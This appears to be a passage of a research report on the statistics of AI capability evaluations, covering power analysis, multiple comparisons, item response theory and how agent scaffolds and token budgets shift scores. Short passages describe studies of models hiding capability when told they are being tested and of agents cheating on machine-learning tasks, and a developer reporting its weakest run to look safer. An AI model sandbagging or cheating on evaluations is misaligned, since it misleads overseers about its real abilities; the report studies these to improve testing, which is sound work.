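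Wang measured the paired noise in practice by comparing every pair of models on many tests, using millions of answers to individual questions. He found that the standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the margin on A's lead would be about 9.5 points, close to the 8.9 calculated from the full results. Outsiders can reasonably use the rule to judge a comparison when a developer publishes only the scores. However, it comes entirely from tests that mark answers as right or wrong, and Wang did not allow for related questions, so it could give too small a margin for a test like DROP.

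Wang also found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually causes more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, it contributed about twice as much to the standard error as the choice of questions did. The same questions are hard for similar models, so pairing cancels most of the noise from the choice of questions but none of the noise from the answers. Repeated runs therefore help much more when a developer compares two models than when it compares one model with a threshold.

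For typical pairs of models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a difference has to reach 12 points to be significant without pairing or repeats. Using either pairing or repeats lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

If randomness in the answers moves the scores of models A and B by 3.4 points each, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4.8 points even if the models were identical. That is slightly more than the 4.5 in the example, so all 21 disagreements could be due to chance. Running each model ten times would cut this part of the noise to about 1.5 points and show whether the models really have different strengths.

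Average scores also don't show how much retries would help an attacker. Wang describes one model that has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the better average, but someone who can check each answer and keep trying would eventually solve every problem with the first. A developer that repeats runs should therefore look at the success rate on each task as well as the average.

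### How many tasks are enough

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Testers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of tasks they need is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / (size of the difference)²

The 0.84 is the number of standard errors by which a true difference must exceed the threshold to have an 80% chance of being detected. With the example's variance of 0.205, the developer would need about 330 tasks to detect a 7-point difference and about 1,800 to detect a 3-point difference.

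With 100 tasks, the evaluation has only about a 34% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. The smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is about 13 points. Low power also makes significant results likely to exaggerate the difference. A would need a measured lead of at least 9 points to reach significance, so if its true lead is 7 points, any significant lead would be an overestimate.

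In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example avoids randomness in the answers by using the probabilities of multiple-choice answers as scores. If the model instead gave one random answer to each question, Miller's other assumptions would imply about 3,900 questions. Asking each question several times would reduce that number somewhat. With 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

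Few dangerous-capability tests are near this size. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, but OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge has 60 questions and Google DeepMind's cyber test had 50 challenges. Tests with only 50 or 60 items can detect a big jump between generations of models, but they can easily miss the gradual improvement from one release to the next.

In its guide *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends power analysis as part of judging a test's quality. It also advises testers to weigh the number of tasks and runs against their cost. Testers should do the power analysis before the test, because with 34% power they would be likely to find no significant difference even if the new model were 7 points better.

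### Testing many models

A comparison at the 95% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when two models are equally good. A developer that makes 20 independent comparisons of equally good models has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Nine models form 36 pairs, so if all nine were equally good, an average of 1.8 pairs would look significantly different.

Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, using scores from Meta's Llama 3 report and applying Holm's correction. The correction sorts the 36 pairwise comparisons from strongest to weakest. The strongest has to pass a test 36 times as strict as usual, the next a test 35 times as strict, and so on until one fails. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, measuring 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction, although each would have passed the usual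 5% test on its own.

The individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas had to reconstruct the results from the overall scores and could not pair them. A paired analysis would probably distinguish more of the models with adjacent ranks. But if score differences of about one point are doubtful with 14,000 questions and no pairing, a ranking of several models on 100 cyber tasks deserves little trust.

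Choosing the best or worst of several results creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests ten equally capable versions of a model once each on the same 100 tasks. If randomness in the answers typically moves each score by 3.4 points, the highest score will usually be about 5 points above the average and the lowest about 5 points below it. A developer that reports only the lowest-scoring version will make its models look safer than they are.

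Corrections like Holm's reduce false alarms but make real differences harder to detect. They suit someone publishing a ranking, but not a developer checking whether any of ten versions has become dangerous, because missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary second test. The developer would do better to take every version that looks worrying and test it again on new tasks.

### These tasks or tasks like them

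A pass rate can measure two different things. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all the potential questions similar to them.

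Benchmark accuracy has a smaller margin of error than generalised accuracy because it excludes variation from the choice of questions. Suppose that A averaged 62% over 20 runs of its 100 tasks, and that randomness in its answers gave the run scores a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The interval would be about 60.5% to 63.5% for its benchmark accuracy, entirely above the 60% threshold, and about 55% to 69% for its generalised accuracy. The developer could say with some confidence that A scores above 60% on these tasks, but could not extend that claim to similar tasks.

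The same thing happens when testers compare models. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, uses results on the science test GPQA-Diamond to illustrate that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), is right for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

For dangerous capabilities, generalised accuracy is nearly always the right quantity to estimate, because attackers will target machines other than the developer's 100 practice machines. Benchmark accuracy would be enough if the tasks covered everything that matters, for example if they included every step of one particular attack.

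Even generalised accuracy only extends to similar tasks, and the random draw is a convenient but false assumption. A few of the developer's employees wrote the tasks, probably favouring the kinds of flaw they know best, so the tasks represent roughly the pool that those employees would produce if they kept writing.

A test author's choice of wording can shift the results on every question in the same direction. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) compared seven small open models' scores on the original wording of eight sets of tasks with their average scores on many rewordings. The scores differed systematically in 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task set, by up to 15 points in either direction. The direction varied between models even on the same tasks, so the wording could also change how models rank.

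A confidence interval for the original questions would not include this error, and adding more questions by the same writers might not reduce it. Jo and Wilson suggest writing several versions of each question and treating them as a group when calculating the interval. For a cyber test, the developer could also vary details such as file names and the layout of the practice network.

### What hierarchical models add

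The formulas so far need a reasonable number of tasks for each score the developer wants to report. But a developer may have only 20 tasks for each step of an attack, and some tasks cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, and claims that the method gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per test.

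The method fits one statistical model to all the results. It treats the data as a hierarchy, with repeated attempts grouped into tasks, tasks into topics, and topics into broader fields such as cybersecurity. The statistical model converts each attempt's probability of success, p, to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It can then add separate effects for the AI model, the topic, the task and the scaffold while keeping p between 0 and 1.

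The main gain comes from partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. Suppose that Model A solves 14, 13, 9, 13 and 13 of the 20 tasks for each of five steps. With 20 tasks per step, luck alone would produce this much variation, so a simple version of the calculation would move the estimate for the third step from 45% nearly all the way to the average of 62%. If Model A instead solves 20, 16, 2, 14 and 10, luck could not plausibly explain the differences, so the estimate for the third step would rise by only a few points from 10%.

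Partial pooling usually makes estimates more accurate overall, but it assumes that nobody had a reason to expect one group to be different. That assumption can be dangerous in a safety test. If a model is poor at nine kinds of attack and exceptionally good at a tenth, and the developer has only a few tasks for the tenth, partial pooling will pull the worrying score down towards the others. The developer should also look at the raw scores, and run more tasks wherever the raw and pooled scores are far apart.

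HiBayES is also Bayesian, so the tester has to specify a prior, which states which values were plausible before the test. With thousands of results the prior hardly matters, but with 20 it can change the answer. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the tester an extra choice, and that checking whether the software has fitted the model properly takes skill. A careful tester would repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report whether the conclusion changed.

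In return, the tester gets a probability that the model's pass rate is above the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% threshold, where it would be strange to call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. With a prior that treats every pass rate as equally likely, Model A has roughly a 65% probability of being above the 60% threshold, and Model B has about 15%.

Keller and colleagues tested a related method, generalised linear mixed models, on results from 22 leading language models and three public tests. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were about as high as those from simple averages, but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Some of these assumptions can be checked against the data, though a test with 50 tasks provides little data for this.

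The method can also distinguish inconsistency in a model's answers from differences in question difficulty. The language models in the NIST study averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. They tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but their answers to the same fallacy question varied more, so retries would help more on the fallacy questions.

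### What item response theory adds

An average score treats every task as equally informative. Item response theory, which many school and university entrance tests use, estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. A common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a number called discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. Once testers know these values, they can compare models that attempted different tasks. For example, a model that solved 55% of a hard set may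 be more able than one that solved 62% of an easy set.

They can also shorten the test. A task is most informative when the model has about an even chance of solving it, so an adaptive test chooses each new task based on the model's results so far. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 192 language models and eight safety tests, most of which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. For several of the tests, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar result on six safety tests, including one on help with biological weapons. The number of questions fell about a hundredfold where questions varied a lot in how well they distinguished between models, and by less elsewhere.

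The estimates can also reveal suspicious behaviour. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones may be hiding what it can do, even if its overall score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models on only some of the questions that they were being tested and should be extremely cautious. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. To detect a model that changed its behaviour on every question, they needed a record of its earlier results.

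Item response theory usually assumes that a single ability explains all the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this assumption was false for their eight tests taken together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A cyber test that mixes phishing with software exploits may have the same problem, and a single ability estimate would then not show that a model is unusually good at one of them.

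The method also needs results from many models. Even with 192, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not get stable estimates without priors. They split the models into two halves, fitted the statistical model to each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating questions in one half still discriminated well in the other. On one test, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them. A developer that has run its private cyber test on five or six models has far too little data to do this alone.

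Another reason Wang is sceptical of short tests is that a few questions, however well chosen, cannot give a reliable result when a model's answers to the same question vary from run to run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer to each question at temperature 0, so their results do not show whether ten questions would be enough for a model whose answers vary. The International Network regards it as an open question whether using cheaper versions of tests is good practice.

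Short tests are least suitable for the hardest tasks. If every earlier model has failed a task, their results set only a lower bound on its difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which every model got the same result, which makes sense for distinguishing existing models. But a developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability needs to keep the tasks that no model has solved, because the first success on one of them may be the most important result in the test.

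## Measuring how much the scaffold changes a score

Model A's 62% comes from a single scaffold. Another scaffold might give 50% or 75%, and repeating the test with the original one would never reveal that difference. To measure the scaffold's effect, a tester has to run the same model on the same tasks with at least two scaffolds. Researchers have done this several times and found differences ranging from undetectable to nearly 48 points.

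### The parts of a scaffold

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a scaffold's work into six jobs:

- showing the model the state of its environment
- choosing what stays in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can read at once
- deciding when to call the model again and when to stop
- carrying out the model's actions with tools
- storing files and notes between steps
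- checking results and recovering from errors

A change to any of these can turn a failure into a success with the same model. The simplest example is the wording of the prompt. GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as looking up facts and reading spreadsheets, marks only the final answer, so a model can find the right number and still fail because it included an explanation in its answer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) avoids this with a prompt that asks for only the value.

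An agent's tools also affect its score, and adding more can lower it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the web company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

On long tasks, the scaffold also has to keep the record of earlier steps short enough for the model to read. In Starace's study, 33 runs ended because the text had grown too long, and 27 of them used the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scaffold where three roles shared one growing record. Starace reran failed tasks with a rule that deletes the oldest tool results first, but 13 runs still failed this way in the final data.

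Retries can change a score even more. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked models to collect trade records, page by page, from a deliberately unreliable data service. GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0, although the pages start at 1, and got an error. In 14 of 30 runs it then tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it kept requesting page 0 until it gave up and submitted no records. With the benchmark's original scaffold, which fetched the pages itself, GPT-4o submitted a perfect set of records in all five runs.

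That scaffold did so much of the fetching, cleaning and submitting that seven different models submitted identical data, and a script with no language model scored 96.8, while two leading models scored 97.5. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still got everything right, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero. The original grader would have made these differences harder to see, because it checked the form of a submission and gave invented records the same mark as true ones.

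A stopping rule can end a run that was going well. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that one scaffold failed 12 of 100 runs because it reached its limit of 40 turns. A scaffold can also stop too early by accepting a wrong answer that a second check would have caught.

### The GAIA experiment

Starace, an independent researcher, published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. He ran each of five models with each of three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions (53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2), three times each, for 6,255 planned runs.

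ReAct, the simplest scaffold, has the model alternate between reasoning and using a tool. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a plan, carries it out, then judges its own answer and either accepts it or asks for more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt. The table gives the Level 2 scores, excluding runs that a software fault interrupted.

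| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus scored 28 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold than with ReAct, with a 95% interval of 21 to 36. The true gain is less certain than this interval suggests, because the fault interrupted 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models on the two planning scaffolds, and those runs may have involved harder questions than the rest. Opus's gain would be 14 points if all its interrupted runs counted as failures and about 31 if they had all succeeded.

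ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the 28 points reflect the tools as well as the structure of the scaffold. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure. Their scores differed by only 1 point for Opus and by about 4 for Sonnet and GPT-5.5. However, Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater than with the executor, and Gemini scored 11 points lower. The intervals for the Haiku and Gemini differences both exclude zero.

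Starace summarises each model with the gap between its scores on the best and worst scaffolds. This measure exaggerates small effects. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 was 6 points, but given the reported intervals, three equally good scaffolds would typically show a gap of about 4 points by chance. There is therefore little evidence that the choice of scaffold mattered for GPT-5.5.

The models also ran without their extended reasoning mode, although the original plan was to use it. A model that already plans at length before acting might gain less from a scaffold that tells it to plan, so the effects could be smaller in normal use.

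### Larger and smaller gaps elsewhere

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concludes that the scaffold affects scores more than any other choice in setting up the test.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models with several scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of the same test, the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini with the SWE-Agent and HAL Generalist scaffolds differed by nearly 48 points.

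The table shows two more results from the leaderboard, along with some that Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected elsewhere.

| Test | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 Medium | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (xAI's own scaffold) |
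| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% (before automatic tuning) | 77.0% (after) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |

Even with only 50 problems in the Mini test, chance would very rarely produce a 34-point gap. The gap probably arises because one scaffold is for general use and the other is built for fixing software. The rest of the table deserves more caution, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose these results to support their argument that testers should disclose their scaffolds, and several come from companies or researchers describing their own improvements. People rarely publish new scaffolds that lower scores, so a collection like this probably overstates the typical effect.

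### Comparisons that found little difference

Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each.

| Scaffold | Qwen: tasks solved | MiniMax: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
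| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in pass rates was 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 18, and most of the other intervals included zero. Token use differed about fortyfold. Each scaffold tended to fail in its own way with both models. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK often submitted a plausible wrong answer or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

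These results are good evidence against a 30-point effect for these scaffolds but weak evidence against a 10-point one. With this much noise, a difference had to be about 13 points or more for the study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed an effect like the 11 points that Epoch AI reported for GPT-5. The paper's breakdown of failures also implies up to two fewer solved tasks per scaffold and model than its pass rates do, a difference of up to 4 points. The pass rates may also be similar partly because Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds almost the same instructions.

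The fortyfold gap in token use may be an overestimate. Goose's figure for Qwen is fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which seems very low for a scaffold that has to resend the task and the model's progress each turn. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds may count tokens differently. The difference in token use is probably still large, but its size is uncertain.

Prasad and colleagues measured how often agents cheat on machine-learning tasks and tested whether the scaffold explained their results. They reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode instead of each developer's own coding tool, and matched each new run to an original with the same data and instructions. Averaged across task types, GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 4.7 points higher in OpenCode and Sonnet's was 4.2 points lower. Both intervals included zero, and the estimated probability that each effect was smaller than 15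 points was at least 99%.

This is evidence about the models' tendencies, which may depend less on the scaffold than their abilities do. A better search tool can help a model find a fact, but it gives the model no obvious new reason to cheat. Starace cites a much larger study with a similar finding. Gringras collected 62,808 results from six models and found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

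### When the effect is large

How much the scaffold changes a score seems to depend most on the kind of task. On a multiple-choice question, the scaffold does little more than present the question and read the answer, and Epoch AI found no clear effect of different prompts on hard science questions. A task that takes dozens of steps gives the scaffold many more chances to lose information or recover from an error. On GAIA's Level 2 tasks, when a tool returned an error, 38% of runs with ReAct still reached the right answer, compared with 57% of runs with the planner-actor-rater scaffold.

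The effect in percentage points also depends on how close the model already is to 0% or 100%. In Starace's statistical model, the planner-actor-rater scaffold multiplied Opus's odds of solving a question by about 3.3. An improvement of that size would have very different effects at different starting points:

| Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 15% |
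| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 97% |

A 2-point scaffold effect on a very hard task, from 1% to 3%, can therefore reflect as large an improvement as a 27-point effect on a moderately hard one. The 2-point change may matter more to someone worried about rare but serious successes.

Epoch AI says that scaffolds affect weaker models more, and Starace expected to find the same. The Level 1 results support this, with gaps between the best and worst scaffold of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. One possible explanation is that Opus found Level 1 easy with any scaffold, while the harder Level 2 questions exposed weaknesses in ReAct that only a strong model could overcome with a better scaffold. Testers have no reason, based on these results, to assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

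Developers increasingly train their models to plan, use tools and check their work. If that training takes place in one scaffold, the model may do worse in others. The higher scores for Grok 4 in xAI's scaffold and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code fit this explanation, but those scaffolds may also just be better. A tester could run each company's model in both companies' scaffolds. If each model did better in its own company's scaffold, training would be the more likely cause. Open models can also show large gaps. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with another.

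Small samples can also produce large gaps by chance. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with four scaffolds on 15 tasks from tau-bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o scored 67% with one scaffold and 40% with another, a difference of four tasks. When they reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same scaffold and settings, its score rose from 73% to 87% because two tasks changed from fail to pass. None of the differences they tested between scaffolds was statistically significant.

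### When the scaffold changes the ranking

If a scaffold adds 10 points to every model, a tester can still compare models fairly by using it for all of them. This no longer works when there is an interaction, meaning that the scaffold helps some models more than others. Suppose that Models A and B scored as follows:

| | First scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 64% |
| Model B | 55% | 68% |

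The new scaffold adds 2 points to A's score and 13 to B's, so the interaction is 11 points and the ranking reverses. A developer that tested only with the first scaffold would conclude that B is less capable than A.

In the GAIA results, GPT-5.5 did best with ReAct, Opus with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Gemini with the planner-then-executor scaffold. The order at the top is uncertain because several scores are close, and Opus loses first place if the interrupted runs count as failures. It is much clearer that scaffold effects differed between models. Starace's test found far more variation in these effects than chance would explain, with or without the interrupted runs. Haiku's and Gemini's scores also moved in opposite directions between two scaffolds with the same tools.

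Rankings also changed on tau-bench. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet for first place under one scaffold and came last under another. This could easily be chance, because the test used only 15 tasks and a rerun changed a score by two tasks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and argue that, among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They propose checking this by dividing the variance in a grid of scores into three parts:

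total variance = variance of the models' averages + variance of the scaffolds' averages + interaction

For Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 in the GAIA table, the model accounts for about 5% of the variance, the scaffold for 62% and the interaction for 33%. Adding Sonnet and Haiku changes the shares to about 75% for the model and about 13% each for the scaffold and the interaction. These figures include noise and the difference in ReAct's tools. The argument therefore holds for the first three models, which have similar abilities, but not for all five. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models.

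Starace cites a study by Ndzomga in which the order of the models stayed fairly stable when the scaffold changed, although their exact scores became harder to predict. The study covered 33 scaffolds, more than 70 model configurations and eight benchmarks. A range of models that wide probably includes many large differences in ability, which a change of scaffold is unlikely to reverse. It is much more likely to reverse the order of two models that are 7 points apart.

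Interactions are harder to measure than ordinary differences because the estimate combines noise from four scores instead of two. On the invented developer's 100 tasks, A's lead over B with a single scaffold has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the noise with each scaffold is independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so the interval around the 11-point interaction runs from about −2 to 24. Detecting a 7-point interaction with 80% power would take roughly 660 tasks, twice as many as detecting a 7-point lead.

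### How far this applies to dangerous capabilities

Cyber tests have the most in common with these benchmarks, because a break-in and a software repair both involve long sequences of commands, errors and revised plans. Large scaffold effects are therefore plausible in cyber tests, but direct evidence is scarce. Vats and Golev included six security tasks. Across both models, 1 of 12 attempts succeeded with Goose and 2 with each of the other two scaffolds, which is far too few successes to compare the scaffolds.

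The scaffold's effect varies more across biology tests. A scaffold has little to do in multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, so its effect there should usually be small. Designing DNA or programming a robot is closer to the coding tasks. In the laboratory trial by Liu and colleagues, a human assistant kept returning error messages to the model, much as a scaffold's retry loop does.

Comparisons on general benchmarks such as GAIA or SWE-bench also miss the scaffold's effect on refusals. A model has no reason to refuse an ordinary programming task, but it may refuse to attack a server, and the scaffold's instructions could make refusal more or less likely.

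The amount of work that goes into a scaffold may also affect the score. Starace cites research by Pimpale and colleagues in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Popular coding scaffolds have many users who find and fix their faults. The scaffold for a private test of dangerous capabilities has far fewer users, so it may leave more of a model's ability unused. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks that models can complete, and did less tuning for the others.

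Nobody can correct a dangerous-capability score by adding an average effect from these studies, so the developer would have to test its own models with another scaffold. Even a modest effect could change its decision. If Model B gained 8 points, the largest difference that Vats and Golev found, its score would rise from 55% to 63% and cross the developer's threshold.

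## Choosing a scaffold and a budget to fit the claim

A developer can use a score like Model A's 62% to support two claims. The capability claim is that someone who set out to use A for break-ins could get it to solve at least 62% of the tasks. The comparative claim is that A is better at break-ins than Model B. The capability claim requires testing A with the best scaffold and the largest budget that such a person would plausibly use, while the comparative claim requires testing both models under the same conditions. These requirements conflict when the best scaffold for A is a poor one for B.

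### One scaffold for all models or the best for each

If testers run every model in the same scaffold, no model can score higher because it had better software, but one can still do so because the scaffold happens to suit it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro in the SEAL scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it gained another 9.5 points in Claude Code. Comparing its Claude Code score with the other five models' SEAL scores would show a lead of at least 9.5 points, although Opus led by less than 5 points when all six used the same scaffold. However, the SEAL score is a poor guide to how well Opus performs for Claude Code users.

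Tailored scaffolds come closer to what a capable user gets, because attackers will also choose tools that work well with their model. But results from tailored scaffolds compare whole systems, each made up of a model and its scaffold, and they favor whichever model received more attention. If a company's engineers spend three weeks on the scaffold for their own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the gap in scores partly reflects that difference in effort.

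Epoch AI also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. This can happen by luck alone. If the invented developer tried ten equally good scaffolds on its 100 tasks and kept the best result, the score would usually be about 5 points too high, as when it picks the best of ten equally capable models. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do.

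### Advice from OpenAI and from governments

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, gives outside testers similar advice in more detail:

| Claim | Scaffold and budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The set-up, the tokens, money and time it used, and why it is a credible stand-in for the claimed capability |
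| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared scaffold or a fixed group of standard scaffolds | The shared conditions, the cost and the known limitations |

Testers who use several scaffolds should choose them before testing, so that they can't keep adding scaffolds until their favourite wins. OpenAI accepts comparisons between separately optimised set-ups if testers label them as comparisons of systems.

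OpenAI asks outside testers to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its own coding agent, when they measure the capabilities of its models. This is reasonable, since many users will work through Codex and a bare scaffold could miss what those users can achieve. But OpenAI also suggests using Codex's open-source version as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models. That could favor OpenAI's models unless testers also use a rival's scaffold and an independent one.

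OpenAI has mixed interests in capability tests because a high score advertises the model but can also oblige the company to add expensive safeguards. Its insistence that avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure therefore deserves more trust than its choice of scaffold for comparisons.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that testers always score every model in the same way, but that how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because testing a model with a poorly suited prompt shows little about what it could do with a better one. The guide does not cover agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them, so it supports OpenAI's distinction more directly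 for prompts than for scaffolds.

To prevent tuning to the test, the guide recommends adjusting the set-up on 70–80% of the items, as a rule of thumb, and reporting results only on the rest. With 100 tasks, that would leave the invented developer about 25 for the final measurement and widen A's margin of error from 9.5 to 19 points. The developer would do better to write extra tasks for tuning and keep all 100 for the measurement.

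### How scores rise with the budget

AISI faces the same choice with budgets. To track progress over time, it gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter cyber tests and uses a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models would solve nearly every task, and AISI could no longer tell them apart.

To learn what the models can do, AISI gives them a far larger token budget. In one set of its short cyber tests, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

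OpenAI's playbook cites a larger effect from AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, where raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI does not say whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, but it is almost certainly relative. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, or 50%, with up to 100 million tokens, so it cannot have gained 59 points. The only model that did better, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps, so a 59-point gain would mean it averaged only about three with 10 million tokens. If Opus 4.6 was the model that gained 59%, it went from about 10 steps to 16, a gain of about 19 points.

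Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. When a curve is still rising at the end of the budget, a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. If A's 62% comes from such a curve, the developer can use it as evidence that A can solve at least 62% of the tasks, but not as evidence that A can't solve 70%.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much testers miss by stopping at the usual budgets. It ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five tests outside cybersecurity, using one simple scaffold. The last column of the table shows the points gained per tenfold increase in budget, assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number.

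| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
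| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

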